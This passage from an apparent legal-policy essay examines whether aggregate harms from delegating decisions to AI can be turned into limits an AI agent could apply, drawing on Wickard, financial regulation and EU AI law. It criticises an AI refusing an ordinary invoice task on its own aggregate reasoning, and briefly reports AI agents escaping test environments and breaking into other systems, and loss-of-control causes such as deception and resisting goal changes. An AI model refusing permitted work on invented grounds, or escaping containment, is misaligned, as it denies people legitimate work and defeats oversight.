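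Suppose an employer asks a law-following AI to take over its invoices. The AI reasons that millions of similar requests would transform the national labour market, cites *Wickard* and refuses. It may be right about the labour market, in which case *Wickard* suggests that Congress could regulate such requests. But Congress has not done so, and the AI would be treating Congress's power to regulate as its own duty to refuse. It would also have to invent the kinds of terms that the wheat law specified, including a total, each employer's share, an exemption for small employers and a penalty. An AI asked to make the 751st delegation in the planning case would make the same mistake if it refused because of *Wickard*.

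The cases are more useful to the AI once a statute exists. If Congress limited delegation, then under *Perez* the AI could not use its principal's tiny contribution as a reason to ignore the limit, unless the statute itself contained an exemption like the one for farms with 15 acres of wheat or less.

| Question | The commerce clause as it stands | The 1938 wheat law, as amended in 1941 | If a state copied the wheat law for delegation to AI |
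|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Congress, by limiting what it may regulate | Farmers with more than 15 acres of wheat | Each local authority |
| What does it add up? | Acts of the same class across the country | The national wheat supply | First decisions by AI agents across the state |
| At what level does the total become unlawful? | At no level; a substantial effect on interstate commerce only gives Congress power | At no level; quotas become possible when supply exceeds normal needs by more than 35 per cent | At no level; the legislature aims for at most 1.4 million a year and divides that total in advance |
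| What makes one act count? | It belongs to a class that Congress may regulate | The farmer exceeds his own allotment | The authority delegates more than 1,400 first decisions in a year |
| What must the contributor then do? | Nothing, until Congress passes a statute | Pay the penalty, store the excess or deliver it to the government | Leave its remaining decisions to people |

### Which delegations Congress could reach

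Congress could probably regulate even very small commercial delegations. A provider that sells AI services in several states takes part in interstate commerce, so Congress could regulate those sales directly. A shop that runs a free model on its own computer to do its accounts is closer to Filburn. It buys nothing, but without the model it might have hired a bookkeeper. If many shops did the same, demand for bookkeepers would fall across the country.

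A town's decisions raise harder questions because a town is governing rather than trading when it grants permission to build, although it takes part in a market when it hires planners or buys software. Congress also may not order state or local officials to carry out a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997). A federal law dictating how every town decides planning applications might violate that rule, but a federal limit on what AI providers may sell to towns would be easier to defend. The state legislature in the planning case would face neither difficulty, because it does not need the commerce clause to regulate its own local authorities.

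Households would be harder to regulate than shops. Suppose a father lets an AI agent order the family's groceries, settle his children's arguments and advise him how to vote. The groceries are part of a market, but *Lopez* and *Morrison* would make it difficult for Congress to aggregate the effects of the other two uses. *NFIB* would probably also prevent Congress from using the commerce clause to make every family pay for a human adviser. Congress would have a better case for requiring a company that delegates its accounts to AI to keep a human accountant, because the company is already doing business.

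### The originalist criticism

Many originalists, who interpret the Constitution according to what its words meant when it was adopted, think *Wickard* was a mistake. The Cato Institute, which supported Ream, argues that the commerce clause originally covered only trade and transport across state lines. *From Weed to Whiskey* (Root, 2026) quotes Justice Thomas's warning in his *Raich* dissent that if Congress can regulate home-grown marijuana, "then it can regulate anything". *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro and Burrus, 2026) frames the issue as who gets to decide. It points out that nobody disputes a state's power to ban home distilling, so states could still outlaw it if Congress's power were limited.

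Jackson had answered part of this criticism in 1942. He cited *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), in which Chief Justice Marshall described the commerce power broadly and said that effective restraints on it must be political rather than judicial. He also reasoned that Congress could not control the total supply of wheat without controlling what individual farmers grew. A single state could hardly have raised the national price, because farmers elsewhere could have sown more. A state that limited delegation to AI might similarly lose business to states that did not.

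This is a strong argument for a national power, but it doesn't prove that the Constitution grants one. The originalists' point about the states is strongest when an activity's effects stay mostly within one state, as the loss of planners does in the planning case. If the Supreme Court overruled *Raich*, that state could still limit what its authorities delegate, but the 751st delegation would remain lawful until the state did so.

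## Financial regulation: systemic-risk designation and limits on single transactions

The wheat law of 1938 divided a national total into allotments that each farmer could obey without knowing what the others had sown. Financial regulators have done much the same with mortgages by setting limits on individual loans. They also designate whole companies for closer supervision when a company's failure could damage the financial system. An AI agent deciding on one transaction could apply a loan limit directly, but designation seldom makes any single transaction unlawful.

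### How sound loans make an unsound system

A family that borrows five times its income may be a good customer for a bank. If interest rates rise, it will probably keep up its payments and spend less on restaurants and holidays. But if a million families cut back in the same year, restaurants close, their staff lose their jobs, and some of those staff fall behind on mortgages that had looked safe. Banks that never made a large loan can lose money too, because they are exposed to the same economy.

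Forced sales can spread losses faster. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. Its lenders don't let it hold bonds worth more than ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2 per cent, the bonds are worth $98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $8 million. It may now hold only $80 million of bonds, so it has to sell $18 million.

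The market can easily absorb one such sale. But if a hundred similar funds hold the same bonds, they all have to sell at once, and $1.8 billion of sales might push the price down by another 2 per cent. Each fund then loses a further $1.6 million and must sell another $14.4 million of bonds. The lenders' limit was sensible for each loan but made the fall in price worse when it applied to all the funds at once.

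The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a milder version in government bonds, where many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries. Reports from market participants suggest that sales by these funds contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs. The effect on British government bonds was limited.

### Designating a company

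After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, which brings together the heads of the main federal financial regulators. Section 113 of the Act lets the Council designate a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. eCFR's *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies* allows this if serious financial distress at the company, or the company's size, activities or links with other firms, could threaten the country's financial stability.

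The procedure has four steps.

1. The Council votes on a proposed designation and sends the company its reasons.
2. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing.
3. Within 60 days of the hearing, the Council makes its final decision. According to the statute, in Justia's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), designation needs two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair. If all ten voting seats are filled, that means seven votes.
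4. The company has 30 days to challenge the decision in a federal court, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary and capricious.

The Council must then review the designation at least once a year. The Federal Reserve applies stricter standards to the company as a whole, including rules on its capital and the cash it keeps available.

The Council has designated four non-bank companies under this section. It began in July 2013 with the insurer AIG, which the government had rescued in 2008, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It added two more large insurers, Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014.

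MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal court in Washington set its designation aside for three reasons. First, the Council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. Second, the Council had described a threat to financial stability in the same guidance as damage severe enough to harm the wider economy significantly, but it never estimated how much MetLife's trading partners would lose. Third, the Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which Collyer thought irrational because heavy costs could themselves weaken the company.

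The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018. By then the Council had lifted the designations of AIG and of GE Capital, which had sold most of its business. It lifted the last of the four designations, Prudential's, in October 2018.

### Companies or activities

The Council has since changed its guidance each time the presidency changed parties, though the latest change is not yet final. In 2019 it decided to deal first with risky activities across the market and to designate a company only if that failed. It also committed to comparing costs with benefits and assessing how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. In 2023 it dropped all three commitments.

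In March 2026 the Council proposed to bring them back. Under the proposal, the Council would pursue a single company only if an activities-based approach did not adequately address the risk (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A new "off-ramp" would give a company or its regulators time to reduce the risk before designation (The MortgagePoint, *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, 2026). The law firm Debevoise expects these changes to make designation slower and rarer (*Back to the Future*, 2026).

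The Council was still working on the final version in July, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's summary of the Council's 29 September meeting does not mention a final version, so the 2023 guidance appears to remain in force.

Starting with activities makes more sense for diffuse delegation, because designation adds up the debts, contracts and customers of a single company. The hundred funds that hold the same bonds could each be far too small to designate, even though their combined sales cause the damage. But the Council has less power over activities. It can recommend stricter standards to the existing regulators, who must adopt them or explain within 90 days why they will not.

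### What a designated company may still do

The day after the Council designated MetLife, the company's staff could sell the same life insurance policies as before. A law-following AI working for MetLife would have had to help it meet the Federal Reserve's standards, but would have had no reason to refuse an ordinary customer.

The Act allows stronger measures in an emergency. PolicyRisk's *Mitigation of Risks to Financial Stability* explains that the Federal Reserve must act if it finds that a designated company or a very large bank seriously threatens financial stability, and two-thirds of the Council agree. It can then restrict particular products or order the company to stop an activity. An AI agent that sold a forbidden product would break the law because of the Federal Reserve's restriction, not because of the designation.

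If a legislature adopted systemic-risk designation for the planning case, a regulator could designate the provider that supplies 375 authorities and require it to help them prepare to resume making decisions themselves. The provider could still lawfully accept the 751st authority as a customer.

### The British limit on large mortgages

In 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK's financial system, became concerned that a growing number of households might borrow too much relative to their incomes. It recommended a limit, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, wrote one into its rules. Mortgages with a loan-to-income (LTI) ratio of 4.5 or more could make up no more than 15 per cent of a lender's new residential mortgages, as the Bank's *PRA review of the LTI flow limit rule* explains.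 A couple who earned £60,000 and borrowed £270,000 would have a ratio of exactly 4.5, so their loan would count towards the 15 per cent, while a loan of £269,000 would not.

If no lender exceeds 15 per cent, the whole market cannot exceed it either, so each lender only had to count its own loans. The smallest lenders were exempt, so the rule did not fully guarantee that the market would stay within the limit.

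Suppose a bank makes 10,000 mortgages a quarter. Until 2017 lenders had to meet the limit every quarter, so this bank could make up to 1,500 of them at or above the ratio. The borrower of loan 1,501 might have the same income, deposit and house as the borrower of loan 1,500, but loan 1,501 would take the bank to 15.01 per cent and break the limit. The bank could make it lawfully if it made seven more loans below the ratio that quarter, because 1,501 is just under 15 per cent of 10,007.

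In 2017 the regulators began counting over four quarters instead. The same bank makes 40,000 mortgages a year, so its limit became 6,000 large loans. If it had made 1,300 large loans in each of the previous three quarters, it could make 2,100 in the current one, and the 1,501st would be lawful. Whether a particular borrower's loan is lawful therefore depends on the counting period as well as the percentage.

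An AI agent that approved this bank's mortgages could have applied either version of the rule. It would have refused loan 1,501, or held it until the bank had room under the limit, without having to decide whether that family was likely to default. The limit bound only the lender, so the family's AI agent could lawfully have submitted the application.

### How Britain loosened the individual limit

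The rule kept the total below 15 per cent partly because one lender could not use another's spare allowance. If a cautious lender made only 5 per cent of its loans at or above the ratio, the rest of its allowance went unused. Mortgage Solutions' *Some 3.9 million mortgage holders still to face impact of higher rates* (2025) reports that loans at or above the ratio made up 9.5 per cent of new mortgages in the third quarter of 2025, and 8.7 per cent on average over four quarters.

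In July 2025 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that individual lenders be allowed to exceed the 15 per cent limit as long as the market as a whole stayed within it. The PRA let lenders opt out of the old rule while it prepared a new one. According to Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026), the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders' conduct, permanently removed the individual cap on 28 October 2026. According to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), the two regulators now calculate the market's total every quarter, and the PRA publishes it.

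Suppose ten banks each make 10,000 mortgages in the relevant period. One bank makes 2,500 large loans, and the other nine make 1,000 each. The total is 11,500 out of 100,000, or 11.5 per cent. This is below the limit of 15,000, so the first bank can exceed its proportional share of 1,500. If the other nine then increase to 1,500 each, the total becomes 16,000, which is 1,000 over the limit. No particular loan can be identified as the one that broke the limit, and the regulators must decide which banks should cut back.

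Mortgage Soup's *Regulators set out framework for higher loan-to-income lending as cap is eased* says that, under the proposals, a lender above 15 per cent would need close board oversight and the ability to reduce its large loans if regulators required it. Lenders would also have to be ready to cut back if the market total became too high. An AI agent that approves mortgages can therefore no longer decide from its own bank's count alone. It also needs the bank's current plan and any new instructions from the regulators.

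The limit may soon become looser still. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter dated 28 October, the Chancellor asked the committee to consider how the limit could better support home ownership. The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold* reports that the committee is considering raising the ratio from 4.5 to 5. Loans at 4.7 times income would then no longer count, so the measured share would fall without any household owing less.

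### New Zealand mortgages and American corn

New Zealand's central bank introduced a similar limit on 1 July 2024. It counts all of a borrower's debts, not just the mortgage. Up to 20 per cent of a bank's new lending to owner-occupiers may go to borrowers whose debts exceed six times their income. For property investors, the same share may go to borrowers whose debts exceed seven times their income.

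The New Zealand limit applies to the amount of money lent, whereas the British one applied to the number of loans. A New Zealand bank that lends NZ$1 billion to owner-occupiers can lend NZ$200 million of it above the ratio. One loan of NZ$1 million uses as much of that allowance as two loans of NZ$500,000. The central bank exempts loans for new homes so that the limit does not discourage building.

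The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts one trader may hold. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity later at a price fixed now. Just before delivery, a trader may hold no more than 1,200 standard corn contracts of 5,000 bushels each, or 6 million bushels in total. The CFTC's 2020 rule set these pre-delivery limits at no more than a quarter of the estimated supply that sellers could deliver.

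For later delivery dates, its formula for older farm contracts allows a trader 10 per cent of the first 50,000 outstanding contracts and 2.5 per cent of the rest. In a market with a million contracts, the formula gives

(0.10 × 50,000) + (0.025 × 950,000) = 5,000 + 23,750 = 28,750 contracts.

A trader must combine all the accounts it controls. Companies hedging against price changes in their own business can obtain exemptions.

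These limits are designed to stop any one trader from becoming powerful enough to manipulate the price, but they do not cap what all traders hold together. Each trader may hold up to a quarter of the deliverable supply, so four unconnected traders could hold all of it without breaking the rule. A delegation rule that only stopped each provider from supplying more than a quarter of the authorities would likewise let four providers supply all of them.

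### Whether lending limits work, and who bears the cost

*The use and effectiveness of macroprudential policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) compared 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Credit, especially to households, tended to grow more slowly when governments used limits and other policies meant to protect the whole financial system. The effect was weaker in countries with more developed and open financial systems, and borrowing from abroad increased, which suggests that some borrowers avoided the rules. Governments often introduce these policies because credit is already growing fast, so a comparison of countries cannot fully separate cause from effect.

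Evidence from individual loans is more convincing. Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues (2024), in *Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles, and Distributional Effects*, used British mortgage records to compare lenders constrained by the 2014 limit with lenders that still had room under it. The constrained lenders made fewer large loans and charged more for them. Other lenders took over much of this lending, but not the loans to low-income borrowers. In the areas most affected, house prices and lending to low-income borrowers grew more slowly.

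*The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya, Bergant and colleagues, 2022) found a similar shift in Ireland. After Ireland limited mortgages relative to incomes and house values in 2015, credit moved from poorer borrowers to richer ones and away from cities. House prices rose more slowly where they had been rising fastest. But the banks that had to change their mortgage lending most also took more risk in corporate loans and securities.

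The limits therefore restrain borrowing and house prices, though nobody can say with confidence how many crises they have prevented. Much of the burden falls on people with low incomes who could have afforded a larger loan. UK Finance, the lenders' trade association, claims that raising the ratio to 5 would allow about half of the lending to first-time buyers that the limit now blocks, according to LBC's *Bank of England considering mortgages worth five times your salary*. Its members would profit from that lending, so the estimate needs independent checking.

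A limit on delegation could have similar side effects. A small authority that struggles to recruit planners might suffer more from it than a large city would, and an authority that kept its planners might delegate school admissions or social care instead.

### From a total to an individual limit

Regulators need four things before they can turn a concern about a total into a limit that one lender or one authority can obey.

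1. They need a unit, such as mortgages at or above a ratio, dollars lent or corn contracts.
2. They need a target for the total. The British 15 per cent was a judgement about acceptable risk, and no study had shown that the system would fail at 16.
3. Some body must keep the count. Each British lender could once do this for itself, but since October 2026 only the regulators have been able to work out the figure that matters.
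4. Somebody must have the legal power to impose the limit. The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation did not bind lenders by itself, so the PRA had to make a rule. The draft of its 2026 amendment, in the Bank of England's *PRA Rulebook* (2026), cites section 137G of the UK's main financial services statute.

In 2012 a U.S. federal judge struck down an earlier CFTC rule setting commodity limits because the agency had assumed that Congress required them, without first deciding whether they were necessary.

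In the planning case, a legislature could supply all four. A cap modelled on the wheat law would be a fixed allowance of 1,400 AI decisions per authority, while one modelled on the British rule would be a percentage. At today's 2,000 applications per authority, a cap of 70 per cent gives the same result. If a recession cut applications to 1,400, the fixed allowance would let an AI agent decide all of them, while the percentage cap would still reserve 420 for human planners.

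The British reform also shows that making a limit more flexible can make it harder for an AI agent to apply. A legislature could avoid this by letting authorities trade their allowances. An authority that wanted AI to decide all 2,000 of its applications could buy an allowance for 600 from one that delegated only 800. Each agent would still have a single number to apply, and the total allowance would stay the same.

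### Many firms and the same AI models

Financial regulators have recently begun to examine shared dependence on AI. The danger arises only when many banks choose the same model. Each bank may choose it because it is the most reliable one available, and its supervisor may agree.

Suppose 40 banks each use a model that has a 1 per cent chance of badly misjudging a type of loan in a given year. If the banks use different models that fail independently, then in more than 99 per cent of years at most two banks will have the problem. If they all use the same model, no bank will have the problem in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 40 will have it at once. Both cases average 0.4 failures a year, and a supervisor who examined only one bank would see no difference between them.

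The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, discussed reliance on a small number of AI suppliers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It found that regulators were still at an early stage of measuring this reliance. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, so they had not yet agreed on what to count.

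The Bank's concern had grown by November 2026. That month's *Financial Stability Report* describes AI as deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers, and notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information. If the agents all sold the same asset at once, they could cause forced sales like those the bond funds caused, but much faster.

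A shared supplier can also stop working. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank advised financial firms not to depend on a single provider of critical software. Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England* reports that an expert group at the Bank added that firms' ability to replace an AI supplier will probably grow more slowly than their use of AI.

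Regulators have so far relied mainly on monitoring and on making firms and suppliers more resilient. Under a 2023 statute, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set requirements for its services. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that the Chancellor has asked the committee to monitor this scheme and the concentration of suppliers. The scheme resembles section 113 because it places duties on a critical supplier but does not forbid another bank from becoming its customer.

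Being able to switch suppliers would not by itself keep people in control, and neither would open competition between AI providers. The financial rules concern the stability of the financial system, so they give a law-following AI no basis for refusing the 751st planning authority. The original British mortgage limit is still an excellent template for a rule that an AI agent could apply to a single request.

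| Question | Designation under section 113 | The original British mortgage limit | The British limit since October 2026 | If a state copied the original limit for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The designated company | Each lender above a minimum size | Regulators watch the total; lenders must be ready to cut back | Each local authority |
| What does it add up? | One company's size, activities and links with others | One lender's new mortgages at 4.5 times income or more | The whole market's new mortgages at 4.5 times income or more | One authority's first decisions by AI agents |
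| At what level does the total become unlawful? | At no level; the Council decides whether the company could threaten financial stability | Above 15 per cent of the lender's new mortgages | At no fixed level for one lender; regulators aim to keep the market consistent with 15 per cent | Above 70 per cent of the authority's applications |
| What makes one act count? | No single transaction counts separately | The loan reaches the ratio | The loan reaches the ratio | An AI agent makes the first decision |
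| What must the contributor then do? | Meet stricter standards for the whole company | Refuse the loan, delay it or make more ordinary loans | Reduce large loans if regulators require it | Leave the remaining decisions to people or buy unused allowance |

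## Systemic-risk duties in EU law for large platforms and general-purpose AI

Two European Union laws apply the idea of systemic risk outside finance. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 includes rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Like the American law on designated insurers, both give a company extra duties because of its effect on a whole system. They are more relevant to diffuse delegation than the American law is, because the harms they list include damage to elections and to society as a whole.

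### Platforms with 45 million users

The strictest part of the DSA applies to a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated it. Under Article 34, the provider must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It does this every year, and again before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe four categories:

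- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The DSA never defines systemic risk in general, and Hacker and colleagues read this list as open to additions.

Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The provider might redesign a feature, change its recommendation algorithm or moderate content more strictly. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

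The Commission's case against the online marketplace AliExpress shows what it expects of platforms. In June 2025 it provisionally found that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. It objected that the company devoted too few resources to moderation, did not properly apply its own penalties to sellers who repeatedly posted illegal content, and relied on checks that dishonest sellers could manipulate. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, this was well over half of the €870 million the Commission had imposed in DSA fines by the end of August.

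The Commission objected to the way AliExpress ran its marketplace. A seller who lists a fake medicine breaks other laws, but one such listing does not prove that the marketplace has breached Article 35, because even a good system will miss some. A marketplace with a poor system can be in breach whichever listings get through.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

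The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt. But many conversations involve no search, and whether the new duties cover them is unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare the decision with Snapchat's designation, which was based on its social network and not its messaging service. They think the chat function may still be a "related system", which Article 34 would require OpenAI to assess.

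This affects how much delegation the DSA can cover. A person who asks ChatGPT to choose her pension plan may get an answer without any web search. A planning agent that a local authority buys directly from OpenAI has even less connection to the designated service, and the DSA probably does not cover it.

An AI tool can also come under the DSA by being part of a platform the Commission has already designated. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X.

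### Which AI models pose a systemic risk

The AI Act, unlike the DSA, has a definition. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it has four features.

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact results from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
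4. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite those capabilities, and the Commission then decides whether the arguments are good enough (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

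The AI Act's main threshold measures how much computation was used to train a model, whereas the DSA's measures how many people use a service. A model trained with half the threshold amount of computation could decide every planning application in Europe without triggering the presumption. The 375 authorities that use the largest provider in the planning case would also fall far short of 10,000 business users.

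Hacker and colleagues make a related criticism of the link to the "most advanced" models. An older model may stop counting as advanced when newer ones appear, even though just as many people depend on it and the risk is unchanged. This would be a serious gap for diffuse delegation, because organisations often keep software for years after something better is available.

### What a provider must do

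Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack.

A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how a provider can fulfil these duties. Its part on safety and security sets out a procedure. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

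1. The provider always assesses four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. It looks for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that the examples include harm to democratic processes.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is.
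4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it takes measures to reduce the risk and, as CSET explains, repeats the process until every risk is acceptable.

In the second step, the provider considers, among other features, whether the harm would compound over time or be difficult to reverse. Both descriptions fit the loss of planners well. But the provider also writes the criteria for what is acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can only challenge them afterwards. The Code therefore has no equivalent to the limit of 700 in the planning case.

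### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

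Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

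These requests may not have been binding. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but also explains that for some AI systems a company need not answer a "simple" request, although it risks a fine if its answer misleads the Commission. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said that all the companies had answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

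On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

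The reported questions all concern how models behave or how the companies handle them, not how many institutions have come to depend on a model. The Commission's practice therefore does not yet show whether it would treat diffuse delegation as a systemic risk.

### Does "loss of control" cover a loss of planners?

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

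The Code's description of loss of control does not fit the planning case comfortably, although an ordinary person might well use that term for it. Every authority can still switch off its agent, and the agent has done nothing to resist its users. But an authority would probably leave the agent running, because it would otherwise have 2,000 applications a year and nobody trained to decide them.

Other writers also use "loss of control" mainly for misbehaving systems. Uuk (2026) describes, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter that applied the term to AI systems that attacked European computer networks. In an earlier review of academic papers, Uuk and colleagues grouped loss of control with misalignment and rogue AI. They put damage to democracy and social changes that may be irreversible in separate categories, and listed the replacement of people by AI among the sources of systemic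 risk. If a provider assessed diffuse delegation under the Code, treating it as a further risk would therefore make more sense than treating it as loss of control.

### A broad and a narrow reading of the AI Act

Whether diffuse delegation can be such a further risk depends mainly on two phrases in Article 3(65). The first requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of this requirement.

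- The most restrictive covers only kinds of risk that less advanced models do not pose at all.
- A middle reading covers risks that are significantly greater with the most advanced models.
- The broadest covers any risk from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too.

They would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one fits the text best. The AI Act identifies high-impact capabilities by computation and test results, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary abilities such as writing text.

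Suppose that 720 of the 750 authorities would have delegated to an older, less capable model if nothing better had existed. The state would have run short of planners anyway, so on the middle reading the shortage is not specific to advanced capabilities. But if only 650 would have delegated to the older model, the shortage would not have happened without the advanced one, and the risk could qualify. This is the but-for test applied to a model's capabilities instead of a person's act.

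The second phrase requires a significant impact on the "Union market". On a narrow reading, only commercial effects count, which excludes a loss of public control over planning. A provider might have to worry about the shortage only if it threatened, for example, to stop construction in several countries. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading in which the market includes the rights and rules that govern it, because the AI Act aims in part to protect fundamental rights. They concede that the text still seems to require a separate effect on the market.

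Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, supports the broad reading because it says that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" its examples, which mention democratic processes, and that these risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But it also describes a single event setting off a chain reaction, which is quite unlike many unremarkable decisions to delegate. The Code's drafting history also supports the narrow reading. Gilbert + Tobin report that early drafts included violations of fundamental rights among the named risks, and the final version does not.

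A provider may treat the gradual loss of human decision-making as a systemic risk, but the text probably does not oblige it to. A provider that left this risk out could cite both phrases and the Code's four named risks, and the AI Office would find it difficult to prove a breach.

It is also unclear which customers the provider should count. Article 55 refers to risks from the use of general-purpose "models" in the plural, so it might require the largest provider to consider its rivals' customers as well as its own 375. But the same sentence also uses "providers" in the plural, so the wording is weak evidence for that reading. Hacker and colleagues think both EU laws overlook the risks from interactions among several agents.

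### Civic discourse and delegated votes

The DSA has neither of these limits. It covers foreseeable harm to civic discourse and elections, whether or not the technology is advanced or the harm affects a market. If tens of millions of people relied on ChatGPT's search function to decide how to vote, OpenAI would have to assess the effect on elections, even if every answer was accurate and every user satisfied.

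This provision is much less suited to official decisions. A planner who approves a garage is not taking part in civic discourse, and elections can run normally in a state with no planners left. The DSA is therefore more useful against consumers delegating their political opinions, while the AI Act's phrase about society as a whole is the better basis for the planning case.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that has complied with the DSA for a model built into a designated service is presumed to have met its corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model creates a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover. If the loss of official decision-making qualifies as a systemic risk at all, it may well fall within this exception.

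### The provider's duty and the model's single act

Even on the broadest reading, the AI Act would not make the 751st delegation unlawful. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to the authority that uses an agent or to the agent itself. A provider would break the law by failing to assess or reduce the total risk, and accepting one more customer would not by itself be such a failure.

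However, a provider can reduce the total risk by changing how its model handles individual requests. Suppose that all three providers design their planning agents to return every tenth application to a human planner. The 250 authorities that have not delegated already decide 500,000 applications a year by hand, while the state needs enough planners for 600,000. The other 750 would now have to decide 200 each, which makes

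500,000 + (750 × 200) = 650,000 applications.

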